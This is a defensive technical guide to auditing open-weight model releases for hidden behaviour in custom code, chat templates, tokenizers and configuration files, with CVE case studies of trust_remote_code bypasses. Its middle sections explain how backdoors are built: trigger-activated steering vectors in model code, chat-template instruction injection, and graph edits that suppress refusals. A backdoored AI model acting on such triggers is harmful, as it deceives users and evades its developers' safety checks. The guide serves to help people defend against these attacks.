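# Checking third-party open-weight models for hidden behaviour outside the weights: custom code, configuration, tokenizers and chat templates

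## What a released model contains besides its weights

An open-weight model is a machine-learning model, today usually a language model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. The weights are billions of numbers that training has adjusted. A program that runs the model also needs the number of layers in the network, the rules for turning text into the integers the network works on, the markers for where a user's message ends and the answer begins, and the conditions for stopping. Developers supply this information in other files, which together with the weights make up the release. Several files in the release are programs or can cause programs to run, so anyone checking it for hidden behaviour has to examine more than the weights.

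Most people get releases from a model hub, a website that hosts models in version-controlled repositories, much as GitHub hosts software. The largest, Hugging Face, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Developers typically publish weights at full numerical precision, which makes the files very large. Third parties, called repackagers, then quantize the weights (round the numbers to fewer bits), convert them to other formats or train them further, and publish the result. Users often download one of these versions instead of the developer's own publication, called the upstream release.

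Much of what repackagers publish is in GGUF, a format that packs everything needed to run a model into a single file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026, and put the format's share of quantized releases there at about 89.5%. (Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, a security vendor, and their co-authors for Fujitsu.)

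### The files

A typical Hugging Face repository for a language model contains the files below. The GGUF format stores nearly all the same information under named keys, which are listed in its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*. NobodyWho, which makes a library for running models locally, describes the recently added sampling keys in *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*.

| File in the repository | What it holds | Where GGUF keeps it |
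|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Architecture, number of layers, vocabulary size, number format of the weights | `general.architecture` and keys such as `llama.block_count` |
| `modeling_*.py`, `configuration_*.py`, `tokenization_*.py` | Custom model code: Python that defines the architecture, configuration or tokenizer | No counterpart |
| `generation_config.json` | Default settings for choosing each next token | `general.sampling.*` |
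| `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary, and the rules for splitting text into pieces | `tokenizer.ggml.tokens` and `tokenizer.ggml.merges`, or a full copy under `tokenizer.huggingface.json` |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | Tokenizer class, special tokens, sometimes the chat template | `tokenizer.ggml.bos_token_id`, `tokenizer.ggml.eos_token_id` and similar |
| `chat_template.jinja` | The program that turns a conversation into one text | `tokenizer.chat_template` |
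| Numbered `.safetensors` files (shards) and `model.safetensors.index.json` | The weights, and a list of which shard holds which parameter | Tensor data, after the header |

The custom-code row is empty for GGUF because inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, have their own implementation of each architecture. A GGUF release therefore gives a dishonest publisher no Python in which to hide behaviour. The specification mentions storing a description of the computation in the file as a future extension. GGUF also puts the template and tokenizer inside a large binary file, so a reviewer needs a tool to see them.

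Repositories vary, and the chat template is the part most likely to be in an unexpected place. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* lists three accepted locations: `chat_template.jinja`, `chat_template.json`, or a field of `tokenizer_config.json`. A reviewer who opens only one of these may be reading a template that nothing uses. Users copy loading commands from the README, although no program interprets it. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs*, a security vendor's blog post, shows READMEs for Apple and Microsoft models that instruct users to permit custom code.

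### From a user's message to an answer

Loading starts when the user's program calls `from_pretrained`, a function in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models. The library reads `config.json` and picks the matching model class, the Python code that defines the layers and the arithmetic inside each one. Transformers includes the classes for established architectures. For a new architecture, an `auto_map` entry in the configuration can point to a class in the repository's own `modeling_*.py`. The library imports that file only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, which is off by default according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Developers have a legitimate reason to ship such code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that a configuration file cannot express a new way of encoding word positions, so without the Python every user would have to rewrite the architecture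 from scratch.

The library next builds the network with random weights and then replaces them with the trained ones, as described in Hugging Face's *Loading models*. The index file maps each parameter to its shard, and `config.json` normally sets the number format. A separate call loads the tokenizer, which converts text to integer ids and back, from `tokenizer.json` and `tokenizer_config.json`. This call can also import custom code. Checkmarx demonstrated a release in which the malicious code was in the tokenizer, not the model.

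A chat template is a small program, usually written in the templating language Jinja, that turns a list of messages, each with a role and some content, into a single text called the rendered prompt. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the list contains a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's messages) asking for answers in the style of a pirate, and a user's question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template puts a marker before each message and a third at the end to open the model's turn. The file `chat_template.jinja` controls every character of the rendered prompt that the user and the application did not supply. Few users would want to write their own template, because even models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can need different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong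 ones drastically reduces performance.

The tokenizer, defined in `tokenizer.json`, converts the rendered prompt into token ids. From these, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The inference engine chooses one using the settings in `generation_config.json`, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it chooses an id that means stop. For Google's Gemma 4, NobodyWho lists id 1 as the end of the sequence and id 106 as the end of a turn. The tokenizer then uses the same vocabulary to turn the generated ids back into text.

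The weights are used in only one step of this process, which takes in integers and outputs probabilities over integers. The user relies on the other files to accurately convert the typed question into integers and the model's output into the words on the screen.

### Code that runs, and text that changes

Files in a release can do harm in two quite different ways.

One way a released model can do harm is by running code on the host, the machine that loads the model. Python from the repository has the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues list reverse shells (which give an outsider a command line on the machine), keyloggers and scripts that copy data out among the payloads an attacker could deliver this way. These attacks don't depend on the model's answers, and the damage can be complete before anyone types a prompt.

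The other kind of harm changes the text the model receives or the answer the user gets, while the host machine behaves normally and runs no unsafe code. A template may insert an extra sentence into the prompt, a tokenizer may map a word to the wrong id, or a generation setting may suppress certain tokens. Fogel and colleagues altered only the chat template to create backdoors of this kind, which are hidden behaviours that stay inactive until a trigger appears.

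Changing a model's output and attacking the computer that runs it are different effects, but a single file can produce both. Custom Python can edit the model's answers or steal a password. A hostile chat template could once execute code on the host through the library llama-cpp-python, which rendered templates without a sandbox (CVE-2024-34359). Sandboxing fixes that flaw, but as Fogel and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop a template from writing a bad instruction into the prompt, since templates are meant to write text there.

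A scanner can be good at finding dangerous code and still miss an altered chat template. Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. An older page, *Pickle Scanning*, describes an antivirus program and a check on which functions certain weights files import. *Third-party scanner*, also from Hugging Face, describes a scanner from the vendor JFrog that analyses code it detects inside model files. All of these search for dangerous code, but an altered template need contain only an if-statement and a sentence of English. Legitimate templates are also full of if-statements, because they format tool calls and switch reasoning modes on and off. Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long, and the backdoor that Fogel and colleagues inserted took fewer than ten. To flag those lines, a scanner would have to determine what the English sentence would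 make a model do, or have a correct copy of the template for comparison.

Fogel and colleagues report that their altered files passed every automated scan on Hugging Face. That result comes partly from a vendor, but it is roughly what one would expect from Hugging Face's own description of the scanners. A clean badge is decent evidence that a file contains no known malware, but weak evidence about anything else. If the badge is missing, the scan may be queued or may have failed, so its absence isn't evidence either way.

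### Who could have changed the files

The checks worth doing depend on who might have tampered with the model. Siddiq and colleagues' threat model covers four kinds of attacker: a dishonest developer, someone who publishes an altered copy, someone who hijacks a publisher's account, and someone who interferes between the hub and the user.

A dishonest developer is the hardest case because the original release is already compromised. The reviewer has no clean version to compare it with, and a valid signature proves only that the file came from the developer who planted the backdoor. The reviewer therefore has to read the code, configuration and template, load the model in an isolated environment and test how it behaves. These checks also catch careless mistakes, such as unsafe start-up code.

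A reviewer can compare a repackaged model with the original. Quantizing changes the weights, so the GGUF file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) won't match anything upstream. But the template, vocabulary and special tokens should mostly survive conversion, and a reviewer can compare them one by one. A difference needs explaining but doesn't prove malice, since repackagers also correct mistakes. GGUF fields that name the source model can help the reviewer find the right original, but the repackager fills them in. A manual page that Debian distributes describes an ordinary command-line tool that can replace a GGUF file's template, change its special tokens and delete metadata by name.

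Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates across those roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories, so fewer than 2% of the repositories can have a template that appears nowhere else. A one-off template in a supposedly plain conversion therefore deserves a close look. A template that matches other copies may still be unsafe, because they may all come from the same altered file.

Someone with a stolen account can replace files in the genuine repository, which keeps its name and download count. Comparing a copy against the upstream repository won't reveal the change, because the upstream files have been altered too. Users who reviewed a version before the theft are protected if they pinned it, meaning they gave the loader a fixed commit identifier so that it fetches exactly that version. Everyone else should review what changed since the last commit they have reason to trust. Signed commits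 help if the thief has the password but not the signing key, though Hugging Face cautions that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that it is safe.

A user's copy of the model can also be compromised even when the hub's copy is clean. An attacker may alter a company's internal mirror, a proxy or the cache folder on a single machine, and Siddiq and colleagues note that a poisoned cache can keep delivering its payload with no further network traffic. Reading the repository in a browser won't reveal these changes. The reviewer has to hash the files on the machine that will run the model and compare the hashes with ones from a source the attacker does not control.

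### When the weights are the problem

Loading a model's weights can run code, depending on the file format. PyTorch, the framework behind most open models, long saved weights with Python's pickle, which stores an object as a series of instructions for Python to carry out on loading. One instruction imports a function and another calls it with arguments from the file. These instructions are meant to rebuild ordinary objects, but they can also import a function that executes any text as Python. Opening such a file can therefore run code on the host even if the repository contains no Python files. Hugging Face's scanner lists the imports without executing anything, though Hugging Face says this method is not foolproof. The scanner described in Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) is stricter and blocks every import outside an approved list.

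Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to prevent a weights file from running code when it is loaded. According to the library's documentation, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header, written in JSON (a plain-text data format), describes each tensor, or array of numbers, and the raw numbers follow it. The format has no instruction for importing or calling anything.

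In March 2023 two consultants spent a working week reviewing the safetensors library's code, according to Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that they found no critical flaw that led to code execution. They did find some missing validation, since fixed, that had allowed files to be valid in two formats at once. EleutherAI, which commissioned the audit with Hugging Face and Stability AI, adds that no audit can prove the absence of flaws. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), and Transformers uses it by default where a repository offers it. However, Trail of Bits still described the use of pickle as pervasive in September 2025. A reviewer should ask why a recent release offers only pickled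 weights.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights file. A repository that uses it can still include a `modeling_*.py` file containing arbitrary code. Safe loading also doesn't prevent the weights themselves from containing a backdoor, which an attacker can add by poisoning the training data, editing parameters directly or fine-tuning. Virtual Prompt Injection, which Fogel and colleagues identify as the technique closest to their own, fine-tunes a model to respond to a trigger as if the attacker's text came before the user's message. The model then acts on an instruction that appears in none of the files a reviewer can read, even if the template matches upstream exactly and the rendered prompt is clean.

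## Custom model code loaded through auto_map

A developer whose architecture is missing from Transformers can wait for the library's maintainers to add it or publish the model's Python code with the weights. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains the second option, using an image classifier as an example. The developer writes one class for the configuration and one for the model, then calls a function that adds the `auto_map` entry to `config.json`.

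### From a configuration entry to running code

Here is a harmless entry for an invented model:

```json
"model_type": "example_lm",
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_example.ExampleConfig",
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "example-org/shared-code--modeling_example.ExampleForCausalLM"
}
```

The first line names the architecture. Transformers has no built-in architecture called `example_lm`, so it needs the lines below. The `AutoConfig` line applies whenever a program loads the model's configuration. The text before the dot names a file in the repository, `configuration_example.py`, and the text after it names a class in that file.

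The `AutoModelForCausalLM` line applies when a program asks for a model that generates text. The part before the double hyphen is a repository name, so the Python for this model comes from `example-org/shared-code`. A reviewer could read every file in the release without seeing that code. Hugging Face's guide uses the double hyphen in its template for an `auto_map` entry, and it lets a developer who publishes several sizes of a model keep one copy of the code, so it is not a sign of malice.

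If the user has set `trust_remote_code`, loading goes as follows:

1. Transformers finds the file and class in `auto_map` for the kind of object the program wants.
2. It downloads that file and every file the first one needs through relative imports, which are lines such as `from .attention import Attention` that refer to a neighbouring file. According to a Hugging Face forum thread, *Interest in preprocessing utilities for multifile model uploads*, the loader follows these imports recursively, so a file three steps away from the `auto_map` entry comes along too.
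3. It imports the file as a Python module.
4. It takes the named class from the module and builds the network.
5. It fills the network with the trained weights.

The third step is the dangerous one because Python executes a file from top to bottom when importing it. The code inside a function runs only when the function is called, but statements outside functions, including those in a class body, run immediately. In an old copy of the loader's source on Hugging Face, one line imports the module and the next retrieves the class. Top-level code in `modeling_example.py` therefore runs before Transformers has built a network or opened the weights, even if loading then stops with an error.

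Configurations, tokenizers and image processors can all have custom classes, so loading only the configuration with the option on is not a safe first check. There is an example in rongjhan's bug report, *importlib error caused by module name with dot*. The user tried to load an image segmentation model, and the import that failed was of a configuration file called `MyConfig`. A reviewer who searched only for files beginning with `configuration_` would have missed it.

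Other software reuses the Transformers loader for custom code. vLLM, an inference engine common on servers, has a function that its documentation describes as the Transformers loader with errors ignored. The model's Python code therefore still needs checking when the model moves from a laptop to a vLLM server.

### What the loading options control

`trust_remote_code` is a single permission that provides no isolation. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, the reference page for the loading functions, advises users to turn it on only for repositories that they trust and whose code they have read. Apart from software flaws that bypass it, the option works as intended, but users misunderstand it. Siddiq and colleagues reviewed more than 600 developer discussions and found many people who thought the flag only allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version.

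A separate option, `revision`, chooses the version. It accepts a branch, a tag or a commit identifier and defaults to `main`, the newest state of the repository, so a user who read the code on Monday may run different code on Tuesday. Hugging Face therefore recommends passing a commit hash when loading a custom model. (Branches and tags can be moved to another commit.)

Transformers has a separate option, `code_revision`, for code that lives in a different repository from the weights. It also defaults to `main`. In the example above, a user who pinned only `revision` would fix the weights and the configuration file, but the owner of `example-org/shared-code` could still change the Python at any time. This mistake is easy to make, apparently even in the library's own code. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* lists a change titled "Forward code_revision to every pipeline loader",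 which suggests that pipelines, the library's shortest way to run a model, had not previously passed the option to every loader.

A reviewer can tell which version of the custom code is running from the name of the imported module. In the path that rongjhan posted, this name includes the repository's name and the full commit identifier. That post concerns Transformers 4.38.2, and the layout may have changed since.

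### Code that changes the model's answers

Custom code can attack the host, as described earlier, but it can also change what the model computes without harming the host. It can do this in the forward pass, the method that takes in token ids and returns a score for every possible next token. The Python code for this method controls how the weights are used. If that code checks for a certain input and then alters the scores, the model has a backdoor even though every weights file matches upstream byte for byte.

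Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) introduced this class of attack in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. They pointed out that an attacker could spread such a backdoor by publishing an architecture's code as open source and waiting for others to reuse it. They also showed that the backdoor can survive retraining from scratch, which a backdoor in the weights would not be expected to do.

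*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), cites a controlled comparison by Langford and colleagues, who put a backdoor into an image classifier's architecture, reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The trigger still worked 96.2% of the time, while a conventional backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. Retraining changes the weights, but the trigger check is in the program's code. So a company that fine-tunes a third-party model on its own clean data should not expect this to remove anything hidden in the `modeling_*.py` file. Replacing that file with a trusted implementation does remove whatever was in it, though there is no equally simple fix for poisoned weights.

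#### How such a backdoor works

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built a recent example for models that take both images and text. They choose one layer in the middle of the network and add a term to its output:

$$\tilde{h}(x) = h(x) + T(x)\,s$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's normal output for the input $x$, a long list of numbers that the later layers use to compute the answer. $T(x)$ is 1 if a secret token appears in the input and 0 if it doesn't. The vector $s$ is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. To compute $s$, the attacker runs two small sets of prompts through the model, one with the target behaviour and one without, and averages the layer's outputs for each set. The attacker then subtracts the second average from the first and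 multiplies the result by a chosen strength.

When the trigger is absent, the extra term is exactly zero and the model computes what the original would, so benchmarks can't reveal any difference. When the trigger is present, Briglia and colleagues could make models answer questions about images wrongly, generate harmful pictures, favour a brand or skew search rankings. They tried this on several model families, including LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. The attacker doesn't need to train anything or have access to the user's data or prompts.

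A reviewer may not see an `if` statement, because $T(x)$ can be an ordinary comparison between arrays, with the code multiplying by the result instead of branching. Model code is full of similar operations, since networks also ignore padding this way. The published listing puts the trigger check in a small module whose name and settings look like routine tuning options. The trigger may be a Unicode character that resembles a common one, so a search for suspicious words won't find it.

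Briglia and colleagues store the vector $s$ with the weights as a bias, a kind of parameter that many layers have anyway. It still stands out because the upstream model has no corresponding array. The attack doesn't require a stored vector, though. Python code can raise the scores of a few tokens under some condition without one, and the weights can then stay identical to the upstream model's.

Backdoors can also be spread out, which makes them harder to spot because no single fragment looks malicious. In their survey, Childress and colleagues distinguish designs in which the hidden computation runs along its own separate path from designs in which it shares layers with the normal computation, or leaves and rejoins it several times, with a partial trigger at each point. They also describe work by Küchler and colleagues on servers that process several users' requests in one batch. Küchler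 and colleagues' modified architecture could leak one user's output to another user in the same batch, or overwrite that output. For a shared server, a check on the forward pass should therefore include whether any operation mixes data from different requests.

According to Childress and colleagues, only 37% of the professional reviewers in Langford's user study noticed an injected sub-graph. This is one study, and the result presumably depends on how long the reviewers had and what they were told to look for. But based on this result, reading a long modeling file from top to bottom and hoping to notice something odd seems like a poor plan.

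#### Stored computation graphs

Some releases include the computation itself as data. ONNX, the best-known format for this, stores a network's weights along with a graph of its operations (multiply these arrays, add this one, apply that function), so that the model can run in many different programs. An ONNX file can therefore hide operations even when no Python is present, unlike a safetensors file, which contains no operations.

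*ShadowLogic* (2025) demonstrates the attack on language models. The attack adds nodes to the graph that detect a trigger phrase at the start of a prompt and then apply a vector, much like $s$ above, that suppresses the model's refusals. It disguises the added logic as standard model functions and hardly changes the parameters. With the trigger in place, the attack succeeded on 60% of malicious queries. This is well short of reliable, but an attacker who can retry failed queries may not need a higher success rate.

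A tampered export tool can insert such logic without the developer's knowledge. In ImpNet, an attack described by Childress and colleagues, a compromised compiler adds the trigger check while translating the model into machine code. The check doesn't appear in the developer's source code, and recovering the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled model. A reviewer who receives both ONNX and safetensors files for a model supported by Transformers can avoid the problem by using the safetensors files.

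Nobody seems to have confirmed an architectural backdoor in a public repository. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Guardian, a scanner made by the security vendor Protect AI. A survey by Childress and colleagues reports that Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 findings across 51,700 models. That total is weak evidence about architectural backdoors because it covers every kind of unsafe or suspicious issue. Guardian did flag some ONNX and TensorFlow files for patterns associated with architectural backdoors, including a publicly available file called `SoccerTwos.onnx`. No public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the flagged branches, and the survey describes them only as suspicious.

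### How common custom code is, and what static analysis finds in it

Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom code is on five model hubs. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) had it. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. In two small collections, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, every model had custom code.

A reviewer is likely to meet custom code more than 1.74% of the time, because that figure counts every repository equally, including abandoned experiments, and the library lacks implementations of new architectures. About 64% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for text generation. The number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peak to the releases of Llama 4 and Qwen3 that month. This is plausible for Llama 4, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to add much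 to the month's total.

Repositories also contain Python that never runs at load time, such as training scripts. To exclude it, the study started from the files that loading can import and traced which functions and modules they call. This cut 128,487 Python files, apparently across all five hubs, to 67,009. Four tools then searched the remaining files. Siddiq and colleagues report these results for Hugging Face:

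| Tool | What it does | Repositories with a hit | Most frequent hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Looks for risky constructs in Python | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78.16% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Matches code against pattern rules | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy used in PyTorch code (42.29%) |
| CodeQL | Queries a database built from the code, including how data flows | 1,894 (5.16%) | "Timing attack against secret" (98.48%) |
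| YARA | Matches strings and bytes against malware signatures | 2,562 (6.98%) | Signature of a 3D graphics file format (82.54%) |

The last column makes these percentages less alarming than they look. An `assert` statement stops the program if a condition is false, and model code uses it for checks such as whether an array has the right shape. Bandit flags `assert` because Python can skip these checks in one of its modes. The warning is a fair criticism of coding style but has no bearing on whether the author is malicious.

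The CodeQL result is probably even less meaningful. The rule looks for comparisons of a secret, such as a password, that take slightly longer the more of the secret is correct, which lets an attacker guess it piece by piece. Security tools tend to identify secrets by variable names such as "token" and "key", which language-model code constantly uses for things that aren't secret. That is a simpler explanation for the 34,132 alerts than the widespread insecure comparisons that Siddiq and colleagues infer. The same overlap in names may explain Bandit's 10,097 findings of hard-coded passwords, since a tokenizer has to define strings like its end-of-text token.

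The most common YARA match in these neural-network repositories is a file-format marker for 3D models. The next most common matches are signatures for code that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, which malware does to hide from analysts. The rules for two virtual-machine products, VirtualBox and QEMU, each matched exactly 1,260 times on Hugging Face and also tie on ModelScope and PyTorch Hub, which suggests that both rules match the same text. The paper's conclusion calls these matches malicious code, but its results section says they mostly indicate artifacts or environment checks, not confirmed malice, which seems right.

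The study found a lot of untidy code and no confirmed malware, but this doesn't show that there is none. A few of the rarer hits are worth a reviewer's time: 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as Python, about 1,560 involving pickle, and 3,803 cases where custom code downloads something from Hugging Face unsafely. In the download cases, the code may fetch a file that the reviewer hasn't seen. Siddiq and colleagues also tried four other scanners, including PickleScan and the general antivirus program ClamAV, which reported nothing in the code that runs at load time. ClamAV searches for known malware and the other three mostly search for payloads inside serialized model files, so one would expect roughly this result whether or not the Python is safe.

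These rules do not detect backdoors in the forward pass. For example, a layer that adds a vector when a certain token appears opens no network connection and calls no risky function, so it matches none of them.

### Reviewing the code

Ideally, a review finds that the custom code is unnecessary. Hugging Face lists `deepseek_v3`, `deepseek_v4` and `kimi_k25` among the architectures built into Transformers. Siddiq and colleagues illustrate custom code with DeepSeek-R1, whose repository defines a class called `DeepseekV3Config`, but the library now has its own class of that name. A reviewer can check whether the custom code is needed by trying to load the model with `trust_remote_code` off. If it loads, Transformers has used its own implementation. Users who copy a loading command from an old README may turn the option on unnecessarily and run the repository's Python instead of the library's.

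A custom model can have the same `model_type` as a model built into Transformers but a different architecture. The Hugging Face guide advises developers to choose a `model_type` that differs from existing ones, but its own example uses `resnet`, which Transformers already has. Reviewers should check the loading messages for missing or unexpected parameters, which mean that the library's version of the architecture isn't the one the weights were trained for.

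#### Finding and comparing the files

If no trusted implementation exists, the next job is to list the code that can run. This has to happen without loading the model, for instance by downloading the repository as plain files. The reviewer should:

- look for `auto_map` in `config.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` and any configuration for an image or audio processor, and write down every file and every outside repository named there
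- follow the relative imports from each of those files until no new ones appear
- note every package that the code imports from outside the repository, because a user who installs an unfamiliar package to make a model work is running that package's code too
- search for places where the code opens or imports a file by a name that it computes while running, since these don't show up as ordinary imports

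The list should also record the commit of each repository, so that the code in use later is the code that someone read.

Comparing the custom code with existing code is a better use of time than reading it from scratch. If a repackager has published the model, its Python should be identical to the Python in the upstream release, and a diff will show any line that isn't. Original releases usually have something to compare with too, because Hugging Face advises developers whose model resembles an existing one to start from the library's files. A "new" architecture may be a familiar one with a changed attention layer, which leaves a few hundred differing lines to read closely instead of several thousand. Some differences are routine, such as the relative imports that developers have to rewrite when they copy a library file.

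#### Reading for effects on the host

A reviewer needs to search the lines that differ, or the whole file if there is nothing to compare it with, for code that does anything beyond the model's arithmetic. Each category below has innocent uses, so the reviewer has to judge whether the particular use makes sense.

| Category | Names to search for | A possible innocent use |
|---|---|---|
| Network | `requests`, `urllib`, `socket`, `hf_hub_download`, `from_pretrained` inside the model code | Fetching a separate image encoder |
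| Files | `open`, `shutil`, `pickle`, `torch.load` | Reading a vocabulary from the model's own folder |
| Processes | `subprocess`, `os.system` | Compiling a fast routine for the graphics card |
| Dynamic execution | `eval`, `exec`, `importlib`, `ctypes` | Checking whether an optional package is installed |
| Environment and time | `os.environ`, `platform`, `datetime`, `time` | Choosing a device or measuring speed |

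Where a call appears in the file matters as much as what it does. A download at the top of the file runs on import, so it is more urgent than one inside a function that nobody calls during loading. Long strings of encoded text are hard to justify in model code, and a reviewer who can't find out what such a string contains should not load the model.

#### Reading the forward pass

Automated tools don't help with the next step, which is tracing how the code uses token ids. A typical language model uses them for very little. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each id, and some code may check for padding. Models that handle images also compare ids with a placeholder to find where the image goes. A reviewer can follow every variable that depends on the token ids and check how it reaches the output. Any route that doesn't go through the embedding needs a reason. If the code compares an id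 with a fixed number, the reviewer can look that number up in the tokenizer to see whether it stands for something expected, such as a padding marker, or something suspicious, such as a rare word or a lookalike character.

The same applies to conditions that depend on information a neural network doesn't need, such as the date, the machine's name, an environment variable or the number of calls to the model. These conditions also matter for host attacks, because Siddiq's team cites work by the security vendor JFrog on malicious code that waits before acting or checks its environment first.

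Custom classes can also alter an answer outside the forward pass. They can replace the `generate` method, which chooses tokens one at a time, or the method that prepares each step's input, or the tokenizer's decoding method. A reviewer should check which library methods the custom classes override. It is also worth comparing the array names in the safetensors header with the layers in the code, because the header would list a parameter that exists only in the repackaged version, like the stored vector in the attack by Briglia and colleagues.

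#### What static analysis misses

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, is difficult in Python because a program can build a function's name from pieces, import a module whose name it works out at run time, or write new code and execute it. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that their tracing may miss code reached in these ways, and treat their results as a lower bound. Static analysis of a repository also can't cover files that the code will download later, or a compiled library whose source is unavailable.

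Checking the graph instead of the source text doesn't solve the problem either. Childress and colleagues conclude that graph inspection and dynamic tests may catch obvious branches but often miss designs that have several branches or that a compiler inserted. Formal verification, which would prove mathematically that no input triggers a hidden path, doesn't yet scale to large networks. Briglia and colleagues propose an audit that inspects the model's code and monitors its internal states. This approach is sensible, but they also designed the attack, so the audit needs testing against backdoors that others have built.

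A reviewer who has to run code that nobody can fully explain can limit the damage by loading it in a sandbox with no network access. This protects the machine and its passwords, but a backdoor in the forward pass can still alter the model's answers, which are meant to leave the sandbox.

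## Configuration files that load code or alter generation

A `config.json` file can be harmful even with `trust_remote_code` off. JSON cannot hold functions, but the loader uses the file's values to decide which classes to build and which other files to download, so one line can be enough to make it import Python code. In 2026 researchers disclosed a series of flaws that let a model's publisher run code on a user's machine after the user had refused permission.

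### A remote kernel named in config.json

One of these flaws, CVE-2026-4372, was in Transformers itself. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) The security vendor Pluto Security found the flaw and published the fullest account of it, *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*.

The flaw involves kernels, which are small routines that do one heavy calculation quickly on a graphics card. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, is one such calculation. Since version 4.50.0, Transformers has been able to download kernels from Hugging Face as Python packages. In the affected versions, loading a model could go like this:

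1. Transformers read `config.json` and copied every key in it onto a configuration object.
2. One of those keys could be `_attn_implementation_internal`, where the library keeps its choice of attention routine. The underscore marks the field as internal by Python convention, but nothing prevented a downloaded file from setting it.
3. If the value had the form `owner/repository`, Transformers treated it as the address of a kernel.
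4. It downloaded that package and imported it, which ran the package's code.

Before the import, Transformers should have checked whether the user had permitted remote code, but it did not. As safeguards, it deleted the internal field when saving a configuration and overwrote the public version, `attn_implementation`, when reading one. However, it did not delete or overwrite the internal field when reading.

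Version 5.3.0 ignores the field, and a similar one for another part of the network, when they come from a file. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones works only if developers foresee every dangerous field.

Sources disagree about which versions had the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database that reproduces the official record, lists every version before 5.3.0 but gives the starting point as unknown. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with the optional `kernels` package. The narrower range is more believable because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the flaw, and Transformers couldn't download kernels before 4.50.0.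 Everyone should upgrade in either case, but the difference matters when working out whether a machine was exposed last year.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the 187 days before the fix, but only about 1.7 million of the `kernels` package. By these counts, the need for this package cut the number of exposed installations by a factor of more than a hundred, although Pluto Security argues that it concentrated the risk instead of reducing it. A stronger complaint is that users had little chance of learning about the problem. The release notes for 5.3.0 mentioned an unspecified security vulnerability among other kernel fixes, and the CVE appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly installs.

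### Refusals that never reached the import

LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, uses a second model to find the points, so its configuration leads to nested calls that load the second model. MITRE's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-5241, explains that the LightGlue code took the value of `trust_remote_code` for these calls from the repository's own `config.json`. If the file contained `true`, the nested call would import the publisher's Python even when the user had passed `False`. The code should have passed the user's setting to every nested call and ignored any value in the file.

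MITRE and GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) lists all versions before 5.5.0 as affected, while OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* lists only 5.2.0, the version mentioned in the description. The description contains no record of tests on other versions, so it is safer to treat all versions before 5.5.0 as vulnerable.

When the inference engine vLLM worked out which class to use for a model, it passed every `auto_map` entry to its wrapper around the Transformers custom-code loader. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-22807, it did this without checking `trust_remote_code`. The check should have been in `registry.py`, before that call. Because the code ran during startup, an attacker needed only some influence over which model the server loaded, not access to the running server.

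vLLM's developers had already fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-66448, in the configuration class for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. According to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, an `auto_map` entry that pointed to a second repository would run that repository's code despite the user's refusal.

Even with both fixes, two of vLLM's model files still allowed remote code. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reports that the files for a Nemotron model and Kimi K2.5 hardcoded `trust_remote_code=True` when loading some components, regardless of the user's setting. This flaw, CVE-2026-27893, was fixed in version 0.18.0.

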